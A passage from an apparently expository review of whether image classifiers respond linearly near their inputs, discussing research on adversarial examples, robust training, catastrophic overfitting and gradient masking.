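| Microscopic | Much less than 1 | No ReLU switches, so the network is exactly linear |
| Mesoscopic | Much less than √d | The usual distance to the nearest adversarial image |
| Macroscopic | √d or more | The network is highly nonlinear |

The two definitions of "microscopic" don't quite match. In a wide network, some ReLUs switch at distances far below 1.

Those switches can have little effect on the score, as a calculation for this random network shows. Suppose the network has 3,072 inputs, like a CIFAR-10 image, and a million ReLUs. A step of length 1 along the gradient switches about 0.6% of the units, or roughly 5,700, and changes the gradient by about 11% of its norm. Yet the change in the score differs from the linear prediction by less than 1% of the predicted change. Each switching unit has an input close to zero, so its output barely changes, and the small errors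 mostly cancel.

In the same network, about half the units are on at x and about half are on when e is the only input, so about a quarter are on in both cases. As a result, f(e) is roughly half of f(x + e) − f(x), so additivity fails even though the network is almost linear around x.

Bubeck and colleagues checked their theory on random inputs to random networks. When d and k were both above 50, a step along the gradient flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but deeper ones needed more input dimensions and units to reach 100%. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved a similar result for a wider class of responses ψ. As the network grows, the perturbation needed to flip the sign shrinks to zero relative to the size of the input.

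Training changes the weights, so these results for random networks may not hold for a real classifier. For an input the size of an ImageNet photograph, the random-network theory suggests a perturbation about 1/388 the size of the input. The ostrich perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues averaged about 1/77 of a typical pixel value, which is about five times larger, but the theory gives this ratio only up to a constant factor.

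### Every bend on the way to an adversarial image

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur found exactly where a network's response bends along the straight line between two images. Their algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time. A layer of weighted sums turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no bends. At a ReLU layer, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once, and a simple division locates the crossing. In the two-pixel network used earlier, the first ReLU's input falls from 2 at x to −1 at x + 6e, so it reaches zero two thirds of the way along, at x + 4e. The algorithm cuts the segment at all such points and passes each part on to the next layer.

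The number of parts could in theory grow enormously with depth, but most units never switch along a given line. The computation often took only seconds for convolutional networks with more than 60,000 units, but it took more than an hour for large ImageNet networks because of their pooling layers. The experiments on adversarial images used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the algorithm to lines from test images to adversarial versions made with the fast gradient sign method. Each line crossed many linear pieces. They reasoned that if the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They also drew lines of the same length in random directions, and divided the density of pieces on the adversarial line by the density on the random line. On one of the two image collections, the median ratio was 1.36 for networks with ordinary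 training, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. So the adversarial line usually crossed more pieces than the random one, but for about a quarter of the images it crossed fewer.

The ratio was lower for robustly trained networks, with a median of 1.22 for adversarial training and 0.98 for DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. Over the same distance, these networks also had up to five times fewer pieces than networks with ordinary training.

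Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. But Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation never required an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same linear piece, and it would be compatible with many slight bends. Their plot of the scores along a line had visible kinks, and they called it piecewise linear.

The higher density of bends on adversarial lines is also unsurprising. These lines cross a decision boundary, and bends in trained networks tend to cluster there. An adversarial perturbation also changes the network's weighted sums more than random noise of the same size, so it should push more units past zero. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation aligned with the signs of the gradient changes a linear score about 44 times as much as one with random signs. If anything like that ratio holds for these networks, 1.36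 times as many bends is a rather small increase.

### When a changing gradient doesn't matter

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised part of this problem, noting that the linear explanation only needs the gradient to be reasonably constant. They therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later piece of the line. The average difference, weighted by the length of each piece, was more than 250%. They took this as evidence that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the network's behaviour along the line.

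This doesn't follow, because most of the gradient has no effect on the score along a given line. Let g(t) be the gradient at x + te, with t running from 0 to 1. Then

f(x + e) − f(x) − g · e = the average of [g(t) − g] · e over the line.

Only the part of the gradient difference that points along the perturbation e contributes to the error in the score. Suppose the gradient at a two-pixel image is (1, 0) and changes almost immediately to (1, 2.5) as we move away from the image. The length of the difference is 250% of the length of the original gradient. But if the perturbation changes only the first pixel, the original gradient still predicts the score perfectly.

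A difference of 250% is compatible with both a small error in the predicted score change and a complete failure of the prediction, depending on the difference's direction. Suppose e is a gradient-sign perturbation, which changes every pixel, and the gradient entries are Gaussian. If the direction of the difference were unrelated to e, the score error would typically be about 11% of the predicted change on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. The error would be smaller if the differences on successive pieces partly cancelled. If the differences pointed mainly against e, the prediction could fail completely.

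Another experiment in the same paper shows that, in real networks, one kind of error can be small while the other is large. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied integrated gradients, a method that takes the change in a network's output from a black image to a photograph and divides it among the pixels. The usual procedure averages the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line between the two images, using enough points for the pixels' shares to add up to approximately the right total. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the shares were still wrong by 24% to 45% on average. This can happen because the shares depend on the whole gradient, while the total depends only on the gradient's component along the line.

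The lines in that experiment crossed an average of about 2,600 to 14,100 pieces, depending on the network. With a better averaging rule, 92 to 223 points were enough to bring the shares within 5% of their exact values, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points. The gradients on thousands of pieces were evidently similar enough for a small sample to represent them.

The softmax may also have inflated the 250% figure. Sotoudeh and Thakur say the starting gradient is the one used by the fast gradient sign method, which is normally the gradient of the training loss. Even if the scores of two classes are perfectly linear, that gradient grows 50-fold when the probability of the true class falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

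Measuring the tangent error of a score would have been a simpler and more direct test.

### Gradients and scores in robust networks

Melamed and colleagues measured almost the same quantity and reached the opposite conclusion. For an image x and a step v, they defined

α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where ∇N is the gradient of the network's output and the double bars denote the L2 norm. An α of 2.5 would be a difference of 250%.

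A small α can be good evidence of linearity, although a large one is inconclusive. Bubeck and colleagues proved that for a step along the gradient, the error in the predicted score is at most the predicted change multiplied by the largest α along the step. If α never exceeds 0.2, the actual change in the score is within 20% of the predicted change.

This guarantee does not extend to random directions, because the gradient predicts hardly any change in them. For an ImageNet photograph, the predicted change in a random direction is typically 1/388 of that in the gradient's direction. An α of 0.1 would therefore allow an error about 39 times as large as the prediction.

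Melamed and colleagues tested two robustly trained networks from RobustBench. One was a Swin-L for ImageNet, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. The other was WRN-28-10, a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-100, which has images like those of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They moved each test image in 100 equal steps, either in a random direction or along the gradient at the original image. The largest change to any pixel value was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. After every step, they calculated α and a second measure, α_part, for the change in the gradient since the previous step.

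The paper presents α and α_part as curves rather than a table of values. In random directions, it describes both measures as "very small", with little variation between images. In the gradient's direction, α_part was still very small, but α was larger and varied a lot.

The larger α understates how much faster the gradient changes along its own direction than along random ones, because the steps in the gradient's direction covered a shorter L2 distance. The random perturbations changed every pixel value by the full limit. The gradient perturbations kept the gradient's proportions, so only the largest entry reached the limit and most pixel values changed by less.

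The small α_part is weak evidence of linearity, because any smooth curve looks almost straight over a hundredth of its length. If the gradient changes by 1% of its original norm at each of the 100 steps, always in the same direction, it will have changed by 100% of that norm by the end.

Melamed and colleagues noted that α was nearly the same for both networks, although an ImageNet photograph has almost 50 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-100 image. They saw this as support for the theory of Bubeck and colleagues, in which α shrinks as the number of inputs grows. But α did not shrink here, and the two networks also differed in design, training data and perturbation size. A good test would vary only the resolution of the images.

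Their most relevant experiment compares the classifier's actual scores with those predicted by the gradient at the original image. For several images, they plotted both along the path to an adversarial version. The actual curves bent somewhat but closely resembled the predicted straight lines. The linear explanation requires this resemblance at the distance of adversarial images.

In the same paper, Melamed and colleagues found adversarial versions of some photographs on which AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, had failed. They noted that the scores looked less linear for one of these, and suggested that the network is less linear in directions where adversarial images are hard to find. If so, choosing images that are easy to attack makes a network look more linear than it is. They didn't report the average score error over a whole test set, so we don't know how typical the nearly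 straight curves are. Both networks were also robustly trained, so the curves don't establish how far the approximation holds for ordinary networks like those Luo and colleagues tested.

### A proof for directions missing from the data

Melamed and colleagues also proved that some trained networks are almost linear at mesoscopic distances, under conditions far from those of a real classifier:

- The network is fully connected, with one hidden layer and random starting weights, and gradient descent trains only the weights of that layer.
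- The units respond smoothly and always have a positive slope. Ordinary ReLUs fail this condition, because their slope is zero when they are off.
- All the training images lie in a flat subspace that leaves out a large share of the possible directions.
- The hidden layer isn't much smaller than the number of left-out directions.
- The perturbation is at right angles to the subspace, and its length is much less than the square root of the number of left-out directions.

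The theorem states that, within the left-out directions, the gradient changes by only a small fraction as the perturbation grows.

The proof relies on training not changing the network's weights in directions missing from the data. For example, if blank pixels are encoded as zero, a corner pixel that is blank in every MNIST image never affects the output during training, so gradient descent leaves its weights at their random starting values. The trained network is therefore still a random network in the directions missing from the data, and the argument of Bubeck and colleagues applies there almost unchanged.

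The theorem offers a plausible reason why a trained network might respond linearly to patterns that never occur in its training images. It doesn't apply to directions in which the images do vary. ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs almost certainly vary at least slightly in all 150,528 dimensions, so the theorem's condition on the data can't hold exactly for ImageNet. The theorem also doesn't cover convolutional networks, which use the same weights at every position.

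### Random directions: first too much change, then too little

Szymkowiak and colleagues followed the linear approximation over a much wider range of distances. They studied encoders, which are image networks without the final layer that computes class scores. An encoder turns an image into a list of features, 2,048 of them in the case of ResNet-50. For each image and distance, they calculated the ratio

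r = average squared change in the features / average squared change predicted from the derivatives at the image,

with both averages taken over random directions. If r is 1, the features move as far as predicted. If r is 4, they move about twice as far, because the ratio uses squares.

Three of the nine ImageNet encoders were ordinary versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny (a newer convolutional network) and ViT-S/16 (a transformer), and three were untrained copies of these. Two others had learned from synthetic images, and the last was a family of adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The main results use 64 validation photographs, each from a different class. For each photograph, the researchers tried 2,048 directions at 17 distances, from an L2 norm of 0.01 to 100 on the 0–1 pixel scale.

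For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, those norms correspond to typical changes of 0.007 to 66 brightness levels per input. This range easily includes the perturbations of Luo and colleagues. For example, a Sign perturbation of 5.3 levels has an L2 norm of about 8.

In every trained encoder, r stayed near 1 at small distances, rose above 1 to a peak, and fell again at large distances. Szymkowiak and colleagues called this pattern "the bump". Its position and height varied between networks and sets of images, and they graphed the positions without listing them. So in random directions, the linear approximation first fails by predicting too little change. In adversarial directions, Luo and colleagues instead found that the true class's score changed at a steady rate and then flattened.

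Training produces the peak, but fitting the training data is not enough. The untrained networks had no comparable peak. In three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it appeared early in training and largely persisted. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network reached 89.5% accuracy on the training images and 10.6% on test images, where guessing would give 10%, and no comparable peak formed. Training on random noise didn't produce one either.

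A network without a peak in r isn't necessarily more linear. In the untrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16, r kept rising up to the largest distance, so the linear approximation failed there too.

Adversarial training moved the peak outwards by a factor of 10 to 30. According to Szymkowiak and colleagues, this happened mainly because the predicted squared change became about 2,000 times smaller, which means the features became about 45 times less sensitive to tiny random changes. The shift therefore isn't a clean measure of how much farther from the image the network stays linear.

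There are two further reasons for caution in applying these results to adversarial perturbations. First, r compares only distances, so it is still 1 if the features move as far as predicted but in a completely different direction. Second, random directions may be a harder test than adversarial ones. The predicted change is small in most random directions, so the effect of a little curvature can exceed it. In an adversarial direction the predicted change is much larger, and the same curvature would matter less. But the curvature may also be larger there, and whether it is can't be determined from these measurements.

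### The range depends on the direction

*Neural Expansion* (2026) compares how far the linear approximation holds in different directions around the same image. Its main test used a fully connected network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. For each of 50 images, the researchers used a singular value decomposition to find separate directions in pixel space and rank them by how strongly a tiny step along each changes the last hidden layer. They then moved along 100 of these directions and recorded the distance at which the linear approximation stopped matching the network.

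| Network | Range in the most sensitive directions | Range in the least sensitive directions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| Trained | about 0.4 | about 1.2 |

Training seems to have doubled the range of the linear approximation in the most sensitive directions and tripled it in the least sensitive ones. In the trained network, the approximation held farthest from the image in the least sensitive directions, which matter less for adversarial perturbations because these follow the directions that change the scores fastest.

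These distances are hard to compare with those in other studies because their unit is unclear. In related measurements, *Neural Expansion* multiplies each direction by 56, the largest possible distance between two of its images. If the ranges in the table are in ordinary L2 distance rather than multiples of 56, they are 56 times shorter.

The criterion for a match also favours insensitive directions. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the true and predicted outputs, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Both lists include the original output, so their similarity stays high as long as the perturbation has changed the output little. Suppose the original output is (10, 0), the gradient predicts (10, 1), and the true result is (10, 3). The change is three times as large as predicted, yet the cosine similarity is 0.98 and the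 approximation passes. Comparing only the predicted and actual changes would avoid this, and might shorten the range most in the insensitive directions, where the original output dominates.

The researchers also found that trained networks have very few sensitive directions. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 sensitivities were clearly above zero. A random direction is made up almost entirely of insensitive ones, which is another reason results for random perturbations may not carry over to adversarial ones.

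### The dispute over the linear explanation

Even a perfectly linear score wouldn't prove that linearity is why adversarial images exist. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised three objections to the linear explanation. They found its formal argument unconvincing, showed that linear classifiers aren't vulnerable to adversarial perturbations for some classes of images, and found that adversarial images for a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s look very different from those for GoogLeNet on ImageNet.

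The formal argument has a gap, because as the number of inputs grows, the score of the image, w · x, can grow as fast as the effect of the perturbation, w · e. Suppose we enlarge every image by turning each pixel into a block of four identical pixels, and copy the weights in the same way. Both w · x and the largest possible w · e become four times as large, so the classifier is exactly as hard to fool as before.

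Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary rather than to linearity. Images of a given kind occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate two classes correctly but be tilted so that it passes very close to the images, in a direction in which they never vary.

One linear classifier can be ten times as easy to fool as another that is equally accurate. Suppose that images have two pixels, that images of one class are all (1, 0) and images of the other are all (−1, 0), and that the sign of w · x decides the class. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both classify every image correctly, but the nearest misclassified point is at a distance of 1 from each image with the first weights and about 0.1 with the second. Reaching that point in the second case mostly means changing the second pixel, which is zero in every image.

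According to Tanay and Griffin, the amount of regularisation, which discourages overfitting, controls how much a linear classifier's boundary tilts. With very strong regularisation, the classifier approaches one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average image, and adversarial perturbations have the least effect. With very weak regularisation, the classifier tilts the boundary to overfit the training data, and small perturbations are enough to change its output. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, considers this account closer to the original one by Szegedy and colleagues than to the linear explanation.

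The third objection is harder to assess. An ImageNet photograph has 192 times as many input values as an MNIST digit, so an aligned perturbation can be much fainter. That could explain part of the difference in appearance, but not differences in the pattern itself.

Later defences of the linear explanation don't address these objections directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the explanation's lasting popularity to the success of the fast gradient sign method, but that method can also work on curved functions.

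Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation, and the theorems do close the gap in the formal argument for random networks. A random network's weights are independent of the input, so as the number of input dimensions increases, the score stays about the same size while the effect of an aligned perturbation grows. Training aligns the weights with the images, so they are no longer independent.

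The theorem of Melamed and colleagues suggests that the two explanations are compatible. In the two-pixel example, gradient descent would never adjust the weight of the second pixel, because that pixel is zero in every training image. If the weight started at 10, the boundary would stay tilted. The theorem shows that a network can also respond almost linearly in directions where training does not adjust the weights. This would explain why a single gradient is enough to find the boundary, while the tilt would explain why the boundary is so close.

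Neither explanation requires the response to be exactly linear, and in ordinary classifiers it isn't. Melamed and colleagues note that attacks that recompute the gradient after every step succeed more often than those that use only the gradient at the original image. If the scores were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same at every step, so recomputing it would make no difference.

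## Does more linear behaviour mean a more robust classifier?

A linear response doesn't make a classifier robust. A score can change linearly but so steeply that a faint perturbation changes the classifier's answer, which Goodfellow and colleagues believed was happening. Even so, some of the robust training methods that need the least computation work by making the network more linear near its training images. In 2026, another group linked robustness to strong non-linearity, but the protection disappeared in their own follow-up test.

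### Why cheap adversarial training fails

For each batch of images, adversarial training first searches for perturbations, within a size limit, that raise the training loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The search usually takes many steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With 30 steps per batch, the search takes nearly all the computing time.

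One step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would find the worst perturbation if the loss were linear in the image, but can miss that perturbation if the loss is curved. Training on the perturbations that FGSM finds can make such misses more likely, because it lowers the loss only at those perturbations. It can do so by curving the loss so that the gradient leads to a harmless perturbation while harmful ones remain nearby.

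Qin and colleagues measured the bending by the largest tangent error of the loss:

γ = maximum of |ℓ(x + e) − ℓ(x) − g · e|,

where ℓ is the training loss, g is its gradient at x, and the maximum covers every perturbation e up to a chosen L-infinity norm. They searched for the maximum with 50 PGD steps, so the true values may be higher. The table gives their results for a 28-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The attack in the third column aims at each wrong class in turn and counts as successful if any attempt works.

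| PGD steps in training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Order of magnitude of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | 0.1 |

From two steps to four, γ fell by a factor of about 100 and the network's robustness rose from none to nearly the highest level this method achieved. Further steps added almost no robustness.

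### Penalising the tangent error

It follows from the definition of γ that, for every perturbation within the limit,

|ℓ(x + e) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |g · e| + γ.

The first term on the right is the change that the gradient predicts, so it measures steepness, and the second measures bending. A classifier can't be wrong while its loss is below 0.69, because the true class then has a probability above one half. So if the loss on the clean image, the largest possible value of |g · e| and γ add up to less than 0.69, no perturbation within the limit changes the answer. With a γ of 0.1 the sum can still be below 0.69, but with a γ of 10 it can't, so there is no guarantee.

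Qin and colleagues therefore added both terms to the training loss, each with an adjustable weight. Their method must still search for the perturbation with the largest tangent error, but the search can be much shorter. With two steps and only the γ penalty, a CIFAR-10 network kept 44.5% accuracy under the strong attack, whereas adversarial training with two steps left 0%. With one step, the penalty gave only 1.6%.

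The saving was largest on ImageNet. With a limit of 4/255, a 152-layer network trained with two search steps classified 47.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. The two-step network was also more accurate on clean images, at 72.7% against 69.2%, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. These accuracies come from 1,000 test images. The 47.0% was the best published result at that limit in 2019, but it is about average for the 30 robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's 2026 survey, which used different attacks.

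The method did not help against large perturbations. At a limit of 16/255, its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its accuracy on clean images was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspected that this limit was too large, since their attack at this size could erase objects from a photograph and add faint new ones.

A more linear loss also makes robustness easier to measure. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training seemed slightly better than the linearity penalty under a fairly strong attack, with 54.4% accuracy against 53.3%. Under the strongest attack, accuracy fell to 48.8% with adversarial training and 51.1% with the penalty. The weaker attack had overestimated the robustness of both networks, especially that of the less linear one.

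### Does the penalty straighten the scores or flatten them?

The loss includes the softmax, so γ can be large even if the scores don't bend. In the earlier example of two classes with perfectly linear scores, the loss reaches about 8 at x + 2e*, but the gradient at x predicts a loss close to 0. If 2e* is within the limit, γ is about 8, which is similar to the values in the worst CIFAR-10 networks. These scores are already straight, so training would have to flatten them to reduce γ.

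Qin and colleagues proved a more general version of this link. For the usual softmax loss, when a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate, |g · e| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the change in loss predicted from the gradient is at most 0.5. A small γ therefore limits steepness as well as bending, which is why the γ penalty can produce robustness on its own.

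Penalising steepness separately still helped. Without that term, accuracy under attack fell from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet and from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. We can't tell from these experiments how robust a network would be if its scores became straighter but stayed just as steep. The linear explanation implies it would be no more robust.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can work for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then fail within about one epoch. The network loses most of its robustness to strong attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

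Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, observed catastrophic overfitting in a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet. Until about epoch 43, one-step training was nearly as good as the alternatives. At epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM, a one-step attack, but only 9.78% under a PGD attack with 100 steps. If its scores had been close to linear, one step would have done almost as much damage as 100. This gap is better evidence of nonlinear scores than a large γ, because the softmax alone can't produce it.

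In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found the same problem beyond the simplest form of one-step training, in several fast methods, including one that starts each step from a random point near the image. Stopping training early avoids the collapse but leaves a weaker network. They proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in nearly the same direction when random noise changes the image. It prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training, but it slowed training because it has to differentiate the gradient itself.

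Other researchers have built on the same diagnosis. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a penalty on the linearity error with a variable step size. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) describes catastrophic overfitting as "intrinsically caused by" local non-linearity, and argues that better starting points and penalties both help because they improve the perturbations that one step finds. However, a random starting point is not always enough, since the Swin Transformer collapsed despite having one.

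There is fairly good evidence that non-linearity causes the collapse in robustness. Linearity and robustness break down together, and penalising non-linearity prevents the collapse. But Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, used a simple network to test whether high linearity is required, and concluded that it might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. The penalties also don't isolate the cause perfectly, since penalising the non-linearity of the loss can make the network flatter as well as more linear.

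### Robust ImageNet networks: straighter or flatter?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the linearity of ordinary and robust networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using a measure that Rocamora and colleagues had designed for work on catastrophic overfitting. They made two copies of each photograph, added a different random perturbation of up to 4/255 to each, and chose a random point between the two altered images. The measure is the squared difference between the true loss at that point and the value on a straight line joining the losses at the two images. This is the squared chord error of the loss for random perturbations.

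All three networks in the table are Swin Transformers. AutoAttack's perturbation limit was 4/255. The gradient lengths are L2 norms averaged over 3,200 photographs.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Average squared error | Average gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.00355 | 28.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.0000186 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.0000082 | 0.31 |

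The average squared error is about 190 times smaller with the gradient penalty than with ordinary training, and about 430 times smaller with adversarial training. A few photographs with very large errors inflate these averages. Averaging the logarithm of the error instead reduces their influence and gives factors of about 110 and 190.

Squaring the errors exaggerates the improvement. The square roots of the three averages are 0.060, 0.0043 and 0.0029, so the errors shrank by factors of about 14 and 21. The gradient became about 93 times shorter over the same comparison. By this measure, a robust network's loss is therefore no straighter relative to its slope, and may be less straight. The calculation is rough because the two averages come from different numbers of photographs and both vary greatly from one photograph to the next.

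Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also divided the sharpest curvature of the loss in any direction by the length of the gradient. The result averaged around 10,000 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for both robust ones. So the robust networks are much straighter relative to their slope in the most curved direction at the photograph, but apparently not in random directions up to 4/255.

Neither measure covers the path to an adversarial image. On another 1,000 photographs, the researchers tracked the loss and its gradient along that path during a five-step PGD attack. Both rose considerably even in the robust networks, so the gradient at the photograph underestimates how much the loss increases farther along the path. Some of this curvature must come from the softmax. All of these measurements concern the loss, so they can't show whether the class scores themselves curve less in the robust networks.

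Low steepness seems to account for much of the robustness. The network in the middle row was trained without adversarial images. Its training loss penalised the L1 norm of the gradient at each unaltered photograph, multiplied by the perturbation limit. That product is exactly the rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts for an FGSM perturbation of that size. The penalty therefore controls the first term in the inequality of Qin and colleagues and leaves out the second. The network still achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with about 60% of the computation.

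The method relies on the loss staying nearly linear, since a small gradient at the photograph doesn't protect the classifier if the loss becomes steep a short distance away. The method also depends on the network's design. The Swin Transformer uses smooth activation functions, whose slope changes gradually. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, accuracy was 16.9% on clean images and 6.8% under AutoAttack. After they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function called GeLU, accuracy rose to 60.3% and 30.0%. Adversarial training did about equally well with either function, at 31.6% and 32.6% under attack.

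Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches on or off, so gradient descent cannot reliably make the gradient smaller. The network's low accuracy on clean images supports this, because it shows that the network did not learn the task properly.

Earlier measurements are consistent with this. Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks, and Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear approximation stayed accurate farther from the image mainly because the features had become less sensitive.

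### A claim that non-linearity protects

Even if steep, linear scores make networks vulnerable, it doesn't follow that non-linear networks are robust, because a non-linear score can be steep too. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless made this inference in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, citing Luo and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues in support.

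Their defence is a filter modelled on the retina, placed in front of an ordinary network. It treats every pixel as a light-sensitive cell. Neighbouring cells exchange current through gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections, so the differences between them partly even out. The filter simulates 300 milliseconds of this activity, rescales the cells' peak voltages to a range from 0 to 1, and passes them to the network. Its settings stay fixed while the network trains.

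Yue and colleagues tested the filter on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with three convolutional networks. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PGD changed it by up to 0.03 over 30 steps. The last two columns of the table are for networks that had also trained on images with random black and white pixels.

| Network behind the filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, noise in training | PGD, noise in training |
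|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.9% | 47.5% | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| VGG19 | 70.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Inception V3 | 56.0% | 43.6% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Other ways of processing the image before classification, such as JPEG compression, left accuracies of only about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. The networks scored about 89% on clean images, and the best results with the filter under attack were close to that.

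To measure non-linearity, they adapted the chord test of Luo and colleagues. They increased an FGSM perturbation in steps of 0.001, recorded the fall in the true class's score, and drew a straight line from the start to the fall at 2e*. Their measure is

N = √(sum of [fall in score − height of the line]² over all steps from 0 to 2e*).

This improves on the 2015 test in one respect. It compares the curve with the line at every step, so it would detect a symmetric S-curve, which checking only the midpoint would miss.

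But N also grows with the length of the line, because the formula doesn't divide by the number of steps, even though the paper calls N a mean square error. If two networks have score curves of exactly the same shape, but the second needs perturbations four times as large to produce it, the second network's sum has four times as many terms and its N is twice as large. A more robust network can therefore get a higher N without behaving any less linearly. N also depends on the scale of the scores, as the errors in the 2015 test do.

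Yue and colleagues describe the filtered network as more non-linear than networks with other defences, but the paper's text gives no values of N. Even if the values do differ in this way, the link with robustness could come from the formula for N. Dividing N by the square root of the number of steps and by the total fall in the score would correct for this.

### How gradient masking imitates robustness

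The attacks in this experiment had an important handicap because they didn't account for the filter's effect on the perturbations. Yue and colleagues computed the perturbations by feeding unfiltered images to the network, and applied the filter afterwards.

After training with noise, two of the three networks were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD took 30 steps and could change each pixel twice as much. With the right gradients, PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as a weaker one-step attack. When it doesn't, the likely explanation is misleading gradients rather than a robust network.

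To test this directly, Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as an equivalent recurrent network, which let them calculate gradients through both the filter and the classifier. The filter then no longer protected against FGSM and PGD, and the perturbations resembled those for an undefended network. The researchers concluded that the gap junctions probably "mask the true gradient".

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial images. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 before passing the image to a linear classifier. Most tiny changes now have no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But a pattern of 8-level changes has exactly the same effect as before. The score is now a staircase, which is highly non-linear over small distances but follows the original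 straight line over larger ones. The adversarial images are therefore about as close as they were before the rounding.

Catastrophic overfitting produces a similar result through training. The gradient at the image leads a one-step attack to harmless perturbations, so the network appears robust until someone uses a stronger attack. In both cases, local non-linearity prevents the attack from finding adversarial images that still exist. High accuracy under attack may therefore only mean that the attack was poor, although low accuracy does prove that the network is vulnerable.

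Several checks can reveal the difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied some of them to their gradient-penalty network:

- AutoAttack includes a method that uses no gradients at all.
- Doubling the number of iterations in most of the attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%.
- Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network left an accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 54% for those computed on the network itself. If masking were the explanation, the borrowed perturbations might well have done more damage.
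- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation limit increased.

Yue and colleagues defend the relevance of their filter by pointing out that the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. That may be relevant to how the visual system learns, but it doesn't protect a computer program, because anyone with a copy of the filter can calculate the gradients, whether or not the program sends signals backwards.

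### Cropping away the perturbation

Luo and colleagues used local linearity to explain why cropping an image can undo an adversarial perturbation. They called cropping a foveation, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Enlarging the crop to fill the network's input changes the position and scale of everything in it.

Let T(x) be the image after cropping. Resizing by interpolation takes weighted averages of pixels, so T is linear and T(x + e) = T(x) + T(e). If the score is also linear near the object, then

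f(T(x + e)) = w · T(x) + w · T(e).

The first term comes from the image and the second from the perturbation. The network has seen objects at many positions and scales during training, so the first term should stay about the same after the crop. But the network has not been trained to respond to a perturbation the same way at a new position and scale. Luo and colleagues therefore expected the second term to shrink, and called this Hypothesis 2.

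They tested it by measuring two changes for each photograph, again using the true class's score without the softmax:

- the change in the clean image's score, f(x) − f(T(x))
- the change in the perturbation's effect, [f(x + e*) − f(x)] − [f(T(x + e*)) − f(T(x))].

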